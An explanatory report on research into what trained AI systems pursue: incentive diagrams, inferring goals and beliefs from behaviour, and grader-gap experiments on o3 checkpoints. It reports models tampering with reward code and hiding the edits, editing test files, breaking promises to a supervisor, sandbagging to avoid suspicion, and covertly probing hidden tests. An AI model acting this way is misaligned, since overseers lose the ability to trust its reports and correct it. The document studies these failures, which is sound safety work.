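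In Turner's view, an incentive identifies behaviour that training would reinforce if it occurred. He still finds it useful to ask what training selects for, mostly to come up with possible failures. Researchers then have to check how plausible those failures are, given how the system learns. The content recommender differs from the agent with the switch because it shows political posts all the time while it is learning, so training has many chances to reinforce showing them. It can learn to polarise users without wanting clicks or knowing that users have opinions. The path from posts through opinions to clicks lets us correctly predict this behaviour in training, but not whether the recommender would look for a new way to polarise people if political posts stopped working.

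If Hubinger and colleagues are right, an analyst needs two diagrams. The first uses the training objective as its utility and shows what training rewards. The second uses the system's own objective and shows what the system has reason to influence. Developers can draw the first from their code, but they don't know the utility in the second. They can still expect many of the objectives a system might have to give it the reasons Omohundro described for seeking survival and resources.

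Mallen's model keeps the graph but widens the utility to include everything that affects which patterns survive, such as developers' tests and decisions about which model to release. It can therefore be used to analyse incentives that the reward function alone doesn't reveal. Under this model, removing a path to reward may leave a schemer's incentives intact. Mallen points out that step-by-step approval doesn't make scheming any less fit, because a schemer can earn approval as a means to deployment.

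In their work on causal influence diagrams, Everitt and his co-authors treat incentives as only one of several factors that shape behaviour. This claim is more limited than their talk of agents' goals might suggest. In the switch example, the incentive is worth 10 in every version, but whether the agent presses the switch within 10,000 episodes depends on how often it tries the switch by chance and whether it plans ahead using predictions of reward.

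## What behaviour can reveal about a system's goals

When we can't tell from the training objective what a system pursues, we can watch what it does, but the same behaviour can fit more than one goal. Suppose two agents each rate the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella at 1, and each carries one whenever the chance of rain multiplied by its dislike of getting wet exceeds 1. The first puts the chance at 0.1 and has a dislike of 20, which gives 2. The second puts the chance at 0.8 and has a dislike of 2, which gives 1.6. Both carry umbrellas, so we can't tell from their behaviour which one dislikes getting wet more.

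Now suppose we convince both agents that the chance of rain is 0.2. The first still carries the umbrella, because 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is more than 1, but the second leaves it at home, because 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than 1. If we raised the chance gradually from 0, the first agent would start carrying the umbrella at 0.05 and the second at 0.5. Dividing 1 by the chance at which an agent starts carrying the umbrella gives its dislike of getting wet.

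A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern generalises this. An agent whose preferences between gambles meet four consistency conditions behaves as if it maximises expected utility (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). Its preferences determine the utility function, apart from the choice of zero point and unit. An observer who could offer the agent any gamble could therefore work out its utility function.

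This works only if the agent believes the probabilities it is given. For a language model, that might require finetuning on documents that state the new fact. The observer must also consider everything the agent might care about. An agent that carries an umbrella out of habit would look like the first agent until we convinced it there was no chance of rain.

### Recovering beliefs from a known goal

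The umbrella experiment sets the agent's beliefs in order to find its goal. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, instead assume the goal is known and work out what the agent must have learned about its environment.

The proof relies on finding the point where the agent's best decision changes. Suppose a system labels machines as faulty or sound and scores 1 for each correct label. It believes that 30% of machines are faulty, so without further information it labels a machine as sound. We then tell it that an engineer has broken the machine with probability $q$ and otherwise left it alone. The chance of a fault is now

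$$q + (1-q)\times 0.3$$

The system should switch to "faulty" when this passes 0.5, at $q = 2/7$. An observer who sees where the system switches can solve the equation for the 30%.

To find causal links, the observer repeats the experiment with another variable held fixed. If the switch comes at a different point when the engineer keeps the machine hot than when it is cool, the system's choices imply that temperature affects faults. Richens and Everitt prove that enough experiments of this kind reveal the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility, including variables the agent never observes. They assume that:

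- the observer knows the utility function;
- the agent's decision doesn't influence any other variable that affects the utility;
- the best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment;
- the agent is told about each change to the environment and responds optimally.

The result holds for almost all diagrams that meet these conditions. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that affects the spread of the utility but never its average. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities contain errors roughly proportional to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

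The second condition holds for most classifiers but not for the content recommender, because its posts change the opinions that affect clicks. Levine describes a later result by Richens, Everitt and David Abel. If an agent can handle goals made of $n$ successive sub-goals, an observer can recover the probabilities of moving between states with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

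These theorems describe a model that the agent's behaviour implies. As Levine points out, they don't establish whether or how the agent represents that model internally.

They also depend on knowing the goal. Suppose the machine inspector considered a missed fault 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. It would label a machine as faulty once the chance of a fault passed 0.4. If it believed that 16% of machines were faulty, it would switch at $q = 2/7$, like the original system. We could tell the two systems apart by breaking a known share of the machines and repairing all the others, so that their earlier beliefs about faults no longer mattered. The original system would then switch at 0.5 and the other at 0.4.

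But that experiment assumes the system cares only about these two kinds of mistake. Levine notes that without further assumptions, behaviour can't reveal both an agent's goal and its model of the world, even in principle, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

### Predicting choices in a new environment

Even when we know an agent's goal, we may not be able to predict what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can predict. They assume that the agent has a causal model of the world and chooses whatever maximises expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, which means its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of each decision in the training environment. The observer has unlimited data from that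 environment but can't see the model.

In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. There are five equally common types of patient:

| Type | Blood pressure level | With treatment A | With treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stays ill | Recovers |
| 2 | 0 | Stays ill | Recovers |
| 3 | 0 | Recovers | Stays ill |
| 4 | 1 | Recovers | Recovers |
| 5 | 0 | Stays ill | Stays ill |

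Suppose all the patients start taking a second drug that sets their blood pressure to level 1. Types 1 and 4 were already at that level, so we know what happens to them. Both recover with B but only type 4 recovers with A, so among these patients, more recover with B than with A, and the difference is 20% of the whole population.

The data don't show how the other 60% will respond at level 1. If the system believes they will recover only with A, it will prefer A by 40 percentage points overall, and if it believes only B will work, it will prefer B by 80 points. Bellot and colleagues give two complete models that fit all the training data but lead to opposite treatment choices.

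When the outcome is either success ($Y=1$) or failure, and the observer has no other information about the case, the general rule is simple. Suppose the change sets a variable $Z$ to $z$. The observer can conclude that the agent will not choose $d^*$ exactly when, for some alternative $d$,

$$P_d(Y=1, Z=z) - P_{d^*}(Y=1, Z=z) > 1 - P_{d^*}(Z=z)$$

The left side is the advantage of $d$ among cases already seen at $z$. The right side is the share of cases that were not at $z$. Here the advantage is 0.2 and the unseen share is 0.6, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of patients had already been at level 1 and the advantage had still been 0.2, the observer could have ruled out A.

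Data from more environments or partial knowledge of the causal diagram can narrow the range of possible preferences. But if the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, no amount of training data lets the observer rule out any decision.

The observer can't determine some of the agent's beliefs at all, such as whether it thinks a person's outcome would have been different if they had belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the possible values for this difference always include zero, so behaviour alone can never show that an agent believes its decisions are unfair in this sense.

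So far the observer has known the agent's goal. If the medical system instead has its own measure of health, and we know nothing about how that measure relates to recovery, its behaviour in the new environment could be anything. Bellot and colleagues consider a system whose measure counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes. In the worst case for B, the system prefers A by 64 points, compared with 40 when the goal was known.

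This assumption alone would never let the observer rule out a treatment. It limits how many recoveries the system counts as failures, but the system could still count every patient who stays ill as a success. The observer would need to assume a limit on that error too in order to predict the system's choice.

### What training on answers can't guarantee

Even an agent with a perfect model of the world can have the wrong goal. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study this problem for systems that answer questions. They start from the challenge, set out by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2021, of training an AI system to report what it believes, even about things its developers can't check.

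Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is true and *honest* if it is the answer the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman can be honest without being truthful. If an agent is sufficiently capable and its observations determine the answer, its honest answer is also the truthful one. Developers might therefore hope to train honesty by rewarding true answers.

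Suppose a system labels programs as correct or incorrect, and an engineer scores its labels. The engineer never makes a mistake on the training programs but would miss some subtle bugs in harder ones. The system could learn to report whether a program is correct, or it could learn to predict what the engineer will say. Both policies get a perfect score in training. On a program with a bug the engineer would miss, the second policy, which Friedl and colleagues call an *evaluation simulator*, gives the wrong answer even if the system has detected the bug.

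The impossibility theorem has four conditions:

1. Training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator is always right during training.
3. The evaluator is wrong in at least one situation outside training.
4. The training method could produce any agent that is optimal on the training data.

Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two utility functions, one that rewards the truth and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. They have the same optimal policies in training, so an agent that pursues agreement everywhere is also optimal there. By the fourth condition, training could produce that agent.

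The same argument applies to any two goals that lead to the same choices in training but different choices elsewhere. It therefore covers *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system behaves correctly in training but competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that training will produce an evaluation simulator, or how likely this is. The result relies mainly on the fourth condition, which depends partly on what developers know. Friedl and colleagues define a training method as indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either. Developers with a reliable theory of which solutions training favours might therefore avoid the problem without changing the feedback.

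Adding harder programs to the training data may make things worse by rewarding the wrong goal. If the engineer makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, the system must repeat them to get the best score. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions of Richens and Everitt's theorem, every fully capable agent is then dishonest. Without the harder programs, though, developers can't tell the two goals apart.

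### Defining intention

Under definitions of intention, an agent intends to influence something if that influence explains why it chose its action. We can't tell from an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions whether the recommender polarises them to get clicks.

In 2018, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a test for whether an agent intended an effect of its action. Suppose the effect had been guaranteed whatever the agent did. If some other action would then have been at least as good for the agent as the one it took, the agent intended the effect. The full definition applies this test to sets of variables, because some effects matter only in combination.

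Take the recommender whose political posts get 0.6 clicks and whose apolitical posts get 0.5, but suppose that polarised users would click on apolitical posts with probability 0.65. If users were going to be polarised anyway, the recommender would get more clicks by showing apolitical posts. It therefore shows political posts in order to polarise users, and the test counts the polarisation as intentional.

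In the original example, polarised users clicked on apolitical posts with probability only 0.3. If polarisation were guaranteed, users would still click on political posts more often (0.6 against 0.3), so by this test the recommender does not intend to polarise them. Yet it would switch to apolitical posts if opinions couldn't change. The test gives this questionable answer because political posts and polarised users are more valuable together.

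In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intention. That test concerns a single action, whereas Ward and colleagues define intention for a policy in a structural causal influence model. They also allow an agent to intend an effect in some circumstances but not others.

We can test whether an agent is trying to bring about an outcome by telling it that the outcome will happen whatever it does and seeing whether its choice changes. If the choice changes, the agent probably made its original choice partly to bring about that outcome. Ward and colleagues applied this test to language models by comparing the models' choices with and without such a guarantee.

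The test does not require specifying the model's utility function, but it relies on the model understanding and believing the guarantee. The model might also change its answer because of the new wording, or because it is imitating what a person in that situation would do. Repeating the test with different wordings would help rule out an effect of wording, but not imitation.

### Measuring goal-directedness

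We can also ask how strongly a system's behaviour suggests that it has any goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues proposed *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* in 2024. It measures how much better we can predict an agent's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function than by guessing at random.

For a single decision $D$ with $n$ options and observations $O$, the measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log_2 \frac{\pi_\beta(D \mid O)}{1/n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid o) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,\,o]}$$

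Here $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy and $\pi_\beta$ is the prediction. When $\beta$ is zero, $\pi_\beta$ gives every option the same probability. As $\beta$ rises, it gives more probability to options with higher expected utility. Of all policies with the same expected utility, $\pi_\beta$ is the most random, which is where the name comes from.

Suppose an agent has two options, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. If it always chooses the better option, its goal-directedness approaches 1 bit as $\beta$ increases. If it chooses the better one 90% of the time, the best prediction also gives that option a probability of 0.9, and the result is

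$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53$$

An agent that chooses at random scores 0.

When we don't know the goal, we can search for the utility function that gives the highest score. We have to limit what this function can depend on, because one that rewards the agent for its own actions would fit any consistent behaviour perfectly.

A high score doesn't show which goal the agent has. Before we change their beliefs, both umbrella agents always carry the umbrella. Both proposed pairs of belief and dislike predict this perfectly, so each pair would score 1 bit for either agent.

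The measure also makes it hard to tell a lack of motivation from a lack of skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) tries to separate the two by testing a model's skills on subtasks, then comparing its performance on the full task with what those skills should make possible. Suppose the subtasks suggest that a model could build a tower 20 centimetres tall, random choices produce one of 10 centimetres, and the model builds one of 16. The model has achieved 60% of the improvement over chance that its skills should allow.

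The tasks required models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to gather information, think carefully and carry out plans. Most did not fully use their abilities. The models' goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate them had only a moderate effect. The experiment measured how hard models worked towards goals they had been given, so it doesn't show what they would pursue without instructions. The results also predate the much more capable agents of 2026.

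### Evidence from inside the system

If we could directly read each umbrella agent's estimate of the chance of rain, we could tell the agents' goals apart without changing their beliefs. Internal evidence could also help with the code checker, because Friedl and colleagues' theorem applies to training methods that rely only on behaviour.

A model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while reasoning, is the easiest internal evidence to read. According to Levine, the researchers who investigated AI agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face relied on transcripts of the agents' reasoning. But he says newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing anything down.

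Researchers can also study a network's *activations*, the values it computes internally. A *probe* is a simple function that tries to predict something from those values, such as whether the model represents a program as containing a bug. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses that information, because the activations might only be correlated with whatever drives the model's answer.

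Researchers can test whether a pattern in a network's activations affects its behaviour by changing the activations. In *activation patching*, they replace some of the activations with values from a different input and measure how the output changes. They can also add or subtract a chosen pattern. Levine describes work by Arditi and colleagues on several publicly released chat models, which found a single direction in the activations that predicted whether a model would refuse a request. Adding or subtracting that direction turned refusal on or off, which is much stronger evidence that the direction affects refusal than prediction alone.

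Refusal is easier to study than a goal because researchers can see whether a model has refused. To identify the code checker's goal, they would need to find separate internal representations of "this program has a bug" and "the engineer will say it has a bug". They could then change each while keeping the other fixed and see which controls the answer.

Those representations are hard to find because a network can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which makes the patterns for different concepts overlap. Researchers often use *sparse autoencoders* to separate them, but Levine says it is unclear whether these tools find the features the network uses or just a convenient way to describe its activations.

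The training data for a probe can also reproduce the original problem. If researchers train the probe only on programs that the engineer labels correctly, a probe for bugs and a probe for the engineer's opinion will fit the data equally well. To tell them apart, researchers need some programs that the engineer would mislabel but for which they know the correct label. They could plant subtle bugs themselves, but they would still have to show that the probe worked on bugs that nobody had planted.

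## Experiments on what trained systems pursue

A code checker that reports bugs and one that predicts the engineer's opinion behave the same way until the engineer makes a mistake. To find out which goal a system has learned, experimenters look for situations where such goals lead to different actions. They did this first with agents in simple games and later with large language models.

### The coin at the end of the level

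In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right end. An agent could therefore do equally well by seeking the coin or running right. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the end, often without collecting the coin.

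This is goal misgeneralisation rather than a loss of skill, which would have left the agents falling into pits or running into enemies.

Placing the coin randomly in a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much rarer. In those levels, running right did not reliably earn the reward, so the two goals were no longer equally rewarded during training.

More varied training helps less against a system that pursues whatever its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that such a system can earn full marks in every training environment as long as it correctly predicts what the grader will reward, so training does not penalise it.

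### Attempts to rewrite the reward function

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic looked for reward optimisation more directly in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a language model on a series of tasks, each with a flaw it could exploit. In an early task, the model could earn reward by agreeing with users' political views, and in a later one by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which they had never trained it to edit.

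The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. In 7 trials it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model that had not been through the series never tampered in 100,000 trials.

Training on small exploits can therefore lead to tampering, but it rarely did here, even though the researchers chose the tasks to encourage it. A model that understood the code and wanted above all to maximise its reward would have edited the code far more often. The count is weaker evidence about models that seek reward through their ordinary answers, because it includes only tampering.

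### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied those ordinary answers. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what a grader rewards influence what it does. The grader can be a reward model in training, a program that marks a test, or a monitor in deployment. High scores alone don't make a model reward-seeking. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game circled to hit targets for points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a grader.

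The researchers change a model's beliefs about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. To change a belief, they finetune the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides, that treat the new belief as fact. They don't just state the belief in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or realise that it was a test. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI system acting on it, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

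Changing one belief is not enough to show why a model's behavior changes. Suppose the documents say that the grader rewards *list comprehensions*, a compact way to build a list in Python, over longer for-loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, it may have inferred that users like them too, or it may use them more because it has just read so much about them.

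Inferences of this kind spoiled the team's first experiments. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that a fictional EU regulation required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, so it switched to comprehensions. Models trained to please different parties all shifted by roughly the same amount, whichever party the documents described.

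The solution was to set two parties against each other and train two copies of the model. One copy reads that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other reads the reverse. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of answers in which the first and second copies use comprehensions, then

$$\text{grader gap} = R_1 - R_2$$

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 50%, a gap of 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the model favoured users instead, the gap would be negative. If it merely preferred comprehensions, or used them because it had read about them, both copies would use them equally often and the gap would be zero.

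The researchers give this formula in their blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). In the full paper they often use log-odds, because a rate that is already close to 0 or 1 can't move much further:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

On this scale, the difference between 50% and 80% is 1.39, and the difference between 95% and 99% is 1.65.

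The team used three style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. They compared every pair drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law was a control because the team expected it to have little influence on how a model writes code.

### Testing the measure on models with known aims

To check the method, the researchers finetuned three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favored the party it had been trained to please. For example, on tasks involving comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 points.

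On three other sets of coding tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The team attributes this to that version rather than to the measure. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, the finetuning instilled the aim of pleasing users less reliably than the other two aims, and the gap still moved towards users on every set of tasks.

This explanation is plausible, but it means a single gap can point to the wrong party. The same version had acted on users' preferences in 72% of 54 separate tests before it read any documents. The documents also weakened the trained aims. Across the three versions, the share of actions that matched the intended party fell from around 70% to around 40%, although actions still matched that party more often than any other.

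Comparing the gap at two stages of training is more reliable than looking at the gap at one stage. If the documents about the grader are more persuasive than the others, that should raise the gap at both stages.

### The grader gap during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

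On average, the grader's gap over each of the other three parties grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The gaps among those three changed much less, so the later model had not simply become more willing to follow whichever party the documents described.

The results varied between tasks. On the short Python tasks, the estimated probability that the gap had grown was above 99% for all three pairings with the grader. On a set of ethical dilemmas, it was also above 99% when the grader was opposed to EU law, but only 17% when it was opposed to users. The researchers don't know why the increase was weaker on some tasks.

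These probabilities account only for the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of answers. Each rate comes from a single finetuning run, and another run might have given a different rate. When the team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within 6 points of each other, but any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents.

The later checkpoint might also have been better at remembering the documents, and it did mention them more often in its reasoning. The team repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly, and the gap still grew. But on 10 of the 14 sets of tasks, this restriction left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so the check is only limited reassurance.

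### Keeping a promise

The team then applied the method to honesty. One copy read that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other read the reverse. Each copy then got a programming task that it could finish only with a restricted tool. To get access to the tool, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use it. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, based on about 300 runs per figure:

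| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often before reading any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour.

With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty and promises made the model more honest in general. The 40% and 24% figures therefore don't measure how often this checkpoint would normally break a promise.

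This salience effect could also have shrunk the early checkpoint's gap by leaving less promise-breaking for beliefs about the grader to affect. Measuring the gap in log-odds partly corrects for this, and the gap is still much larger for the late checkpoint (4.2) than for the early one (0.7). The researchers found the same pattern in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

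Because neither checkpoint had received safety training, the results don't show how the released o3 model would behave. Safety training might make a model's honesty less dependent on the grader, or it might teach the model that graders reward honesty in situations like those in that training. In the second case, the model would behave better in those situations but remain just as sensitive to the grader.

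### Models trained to cheat

The measure should give higher values for models that have learned to cheat for reward. Redwood Research supplied two such models, based on gpt-oss-120b and the open model Kimi K2.5. Both had received rewards for code that passed tests and had learned to edit the test files.

Cheating raised gpt-oss-120b's average grader gap from 33 to 86 points, and Kimi K2.5's from 2 to 15. The smaller increase fits Redwood's impression that Kimi K2.5 had learned cheating less thoroughly. These averages cover one style choice, between comprehensions and loops, on the short Python tasks. The gap also rose in most other results, but on the promise task, some of Kimi K2.5's gaps were smaller or negative after the training, with wide margins of error.

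The documents never mentioned editing tests, and comprehensions have nothing to do with cheating. The models therefore seem to have learned both a particular trick and a broader tendency to satisfy graders. This is the best independent support for the measure, because its designers did not train these models.

### When the belief is in the prompt

The researchers also tried stating the preferences in the prompt, which takes far fewer resources, but they did not find the same increase. When the preferences were stated in the system or developer instructions, the early o3 checkpoint had larger grader gaps than the late one. When they were stated in the user's message, the late checkpoint had a larger gap over users (69 points versus 56) but about the same gap over OpenAI's leadership (48 versus 50). Five other prompt-based tests gave no consistent order among the checkpoints.

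Small changes in wording could reverse the result. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model with safety training, had grader gaps of 19 and 40 points when the preferences were in the user's message. After the researchers added a short label that hinted at a hidden bug, the gaps became −9 and −5.

The team's main explanation is that later models reason more about what a test is for, so their answers may reflect what they think the researchers want. The late o3 checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would reduce its gaps.

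They trust the documents more partly because these show the increase they expected. That is a weak argument, because the experiment was meant to test for that increase. They acknowledge that the prompt-based results could fit either a growing tendency to seek reward or a shrinking one. The tests on models with known aims don't establish which method is more reliable either, since the prompt-based method also identified the right party when the researchers told models whom to please.

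The researchers have published their documents, so others can repeat the experiments on open models. Repeating the o3 experiments, however, would require access to OpenAI's checkpoints. No independent replication or detailed criticism seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

The team is unsure whether the method will work on more capable models, which may detect that the documents are false. A search of about 80,000 answers found one that raised the possibility that the information about the grader was a red herring. But the search could find only doubts that models expressed.

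### Sensitivity to a grader and preference for reward

Turner predicted that reinforcement learning would not spontaneously produce a system that prefers reward to completing its task. A grader gap on style does not contradict this prediction, because code works equally well with single or double quotation marks, so a model can satisfy the grader without giving up any part of the task.

The honesty experiment is a closer test. When the grader rewards honesty, a model has to leave the task unfinished to score well. The late checkpoint did not break its promise in 91% of these runs, above the 70% threshold in Turner's first condition. But the early checkpoint did not break its promise in 76% of them, despite being much less sensitive to the grader, so a high rate alone doesn't show a preference for reward. A model might keep a promise because it values honesty, or because it has just read a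 lot about honesty.

The late checkpoint's 78-point gap shows that its honesty depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader. However, Turner asks for evidence from varied tasks, and for evidence that a system tries to influence the reward signal itself. In these experiments, the models changed their answers to suit the grader but did not interfere with the grading.

In an example the researchers chose as an illustration, a user asked the late checkpoint for a random odd number, but metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. It chose reward over the user's request, though it might have taken the metadata as part of its instructions.

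These results support the claim that reinforcement learning can make a model's choices depend more on what it thinks the grader rewards. This claim is weaker than the one Turner rejects, but it still matters for incentive analysis. A model with this tendency may act on an incentive that training never reinforced if it believes the grader would reward the action.

### Reward as an end or a means

A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a way to avoid modification or gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish between these motives, because under oversight both lead a model to do what it thinks the grader rewards.

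This is true of their experiments, but not of oversight in general. Suppose two models have the same grader, and both know it gives 10 points for an action that will lead developers to withdraw the model and 1 point for one that will keep it in use. If the first model wants only points, it will choose the 10-point action, while if the second wants points in order to stay in use, it will choose the 1-point action.

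The document method could be adapted to test this. One copy of a model would learn that high scores lead to deployment, and the other that they lead to replacement. If the model wanted approval only for its own sake, both copies should seek high scores equally. The documents in the 2026 experiments varied what the grader rewards, not what happens to a model that scores well.

*Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, suggests that developers could probably notice an idealised reward-seeker, at least at first, by using "honest tests", such as truthfully offering a model reward for doing something the developers would normally object to. A model that wanted only reward would accept, while one with a long-term goal might refuse to avoid revealing itself. The o3 checkpoints would be hard to test this way, because they often reason at length about what a situation is really testing and might suspect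 that a truthful offer was a trick.

### What models write about their graders

Some models discuss their graders without being asked to. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned trying to satisfy a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to suit one in 39–42%. A language model assigned these labels, and the team considers them noisy. If the labels are roughly right, someone who read only the models' reasoning would miss some cases where they acted to suit a grader.

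Højmark and colleagues also collect reports on other models from 2026. Early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their answers accordingly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

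Anthropic also found signs of grader awareness in its models' activations. A monitor detected them in about 5% of sampled training episodes from Claude Opus 4.8, although neither the prompts nor the model's written output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation was affecting what it did. But Anthropic described the changes as mostly superficial, such as fewer habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and saw no serious increase in misbehaviour.

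Højmark and colleagues count Anthropic's internal findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. A model can realise that its work will be graded and still do what the user wants. Even statements about reward are ambiguous, since "this will get a high score" may be a loose way of saying that an answer is good. The Mythos case doesn't fit a simple desire for a high score, because a model that wanted only the highest score would have submitted the perfect solution, unless it expected to lose more by getting caught.
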